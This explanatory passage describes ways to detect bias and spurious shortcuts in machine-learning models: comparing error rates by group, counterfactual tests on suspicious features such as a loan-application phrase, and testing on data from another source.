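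Comparing results by group is another direct test. It would have shown that the bar exam model predicted failure for every Black man and no one else. A hospital could catch the biased pneumonia model by counting false alarms among patients over 80. CFPB examiners found disparities in credit card lending by comparing results this way. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, which reports interviews in the UK, a biomedical scientist described an AI system that missed certain cell abnormalities in minority patients. A laboratory could measure that difference in error rates too.

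A third test uses cases in which a suspicious feature points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) applies it to text classifiers. Suppose a lender suspects that the phrase "consolidate my debts" leads its model to predict default. It could compare the model's predictions for 300 borrowers who used the phrase and repaid with those for 300 who repaid without having used it. If the model had predicted default for 90 of the first group and 45 of the second, the lender would have evidence for its suspicion but not proof, because people who use the phrase may also have larger debts. *UNMASK* therefore uses this comparison as a first screening, before testing altered versions of the text.

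Direct tests can miss faults too. A lender that does not record religion cannot compare its error rates by religion. Inaccurate records can also make group error rates wrong, as in the heart failure example. If the model uses sex as an input, a hospital could still detect that fault by changing only the patient's recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes.

Testing a model on data from a different source can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. The hand X-ray model would make many more errors at a hospital where the tag is unrelated to age. The drop in accuracy would not reveal the cause, but it would give the developers a reason to look for one and a set of wrong predictions on tagged images to explain.
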